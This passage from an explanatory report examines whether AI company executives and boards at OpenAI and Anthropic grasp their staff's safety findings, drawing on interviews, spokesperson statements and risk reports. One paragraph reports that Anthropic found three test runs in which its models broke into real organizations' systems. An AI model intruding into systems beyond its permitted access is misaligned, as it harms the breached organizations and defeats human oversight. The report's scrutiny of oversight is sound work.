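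The accounts don't necessarily conflict. A senior researcher may not be one of the executives who decide on releases, and the people Mills interviewed may have had different companies in mind. An executive could also fear advanced AI in general while underestimating a particular test result, just as NASA's managers knew that spaceflight was dangerous but misjudged one foam strike. Coxon's account also suggests that if executives soften their language for the press, directors, especially those outside the company, can't judge from public statements how worried the executives are.

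This evidence is limited because two dozen people are a small share of the staff at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills does not report how many of the two dozen thought executives were out of touch. But the sources could describe internal models that few outsiders have seen, and other staff might have stayed quiet because they feared the company.

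An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson cited delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson addressed whether executives understood what their staff were finding.

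### What happens in private briefings

Public documents cannot settle that question. A risk report shows what a company was willing to publish, after its staff had considered competitors, regulators and the press. Executives may have heard something much blunter in a meeting, or only the one-word rating. Even the private version of Anthropic's report, which expressed less certainty than the public one, doesn't show what directors read or asked, or how long they spent on it.

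In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about this danger beforehand. The answer would help show whether a warning failed to reach the company's leaders or nobody gave one.

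The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it. Such a review could cover the board's briefings as well as the report. A reviewer could compare the board's papers with the private report, then ask a few directors what they thought the rating meant. Employee-like access may not be enough for this, because most employees never see board papers.
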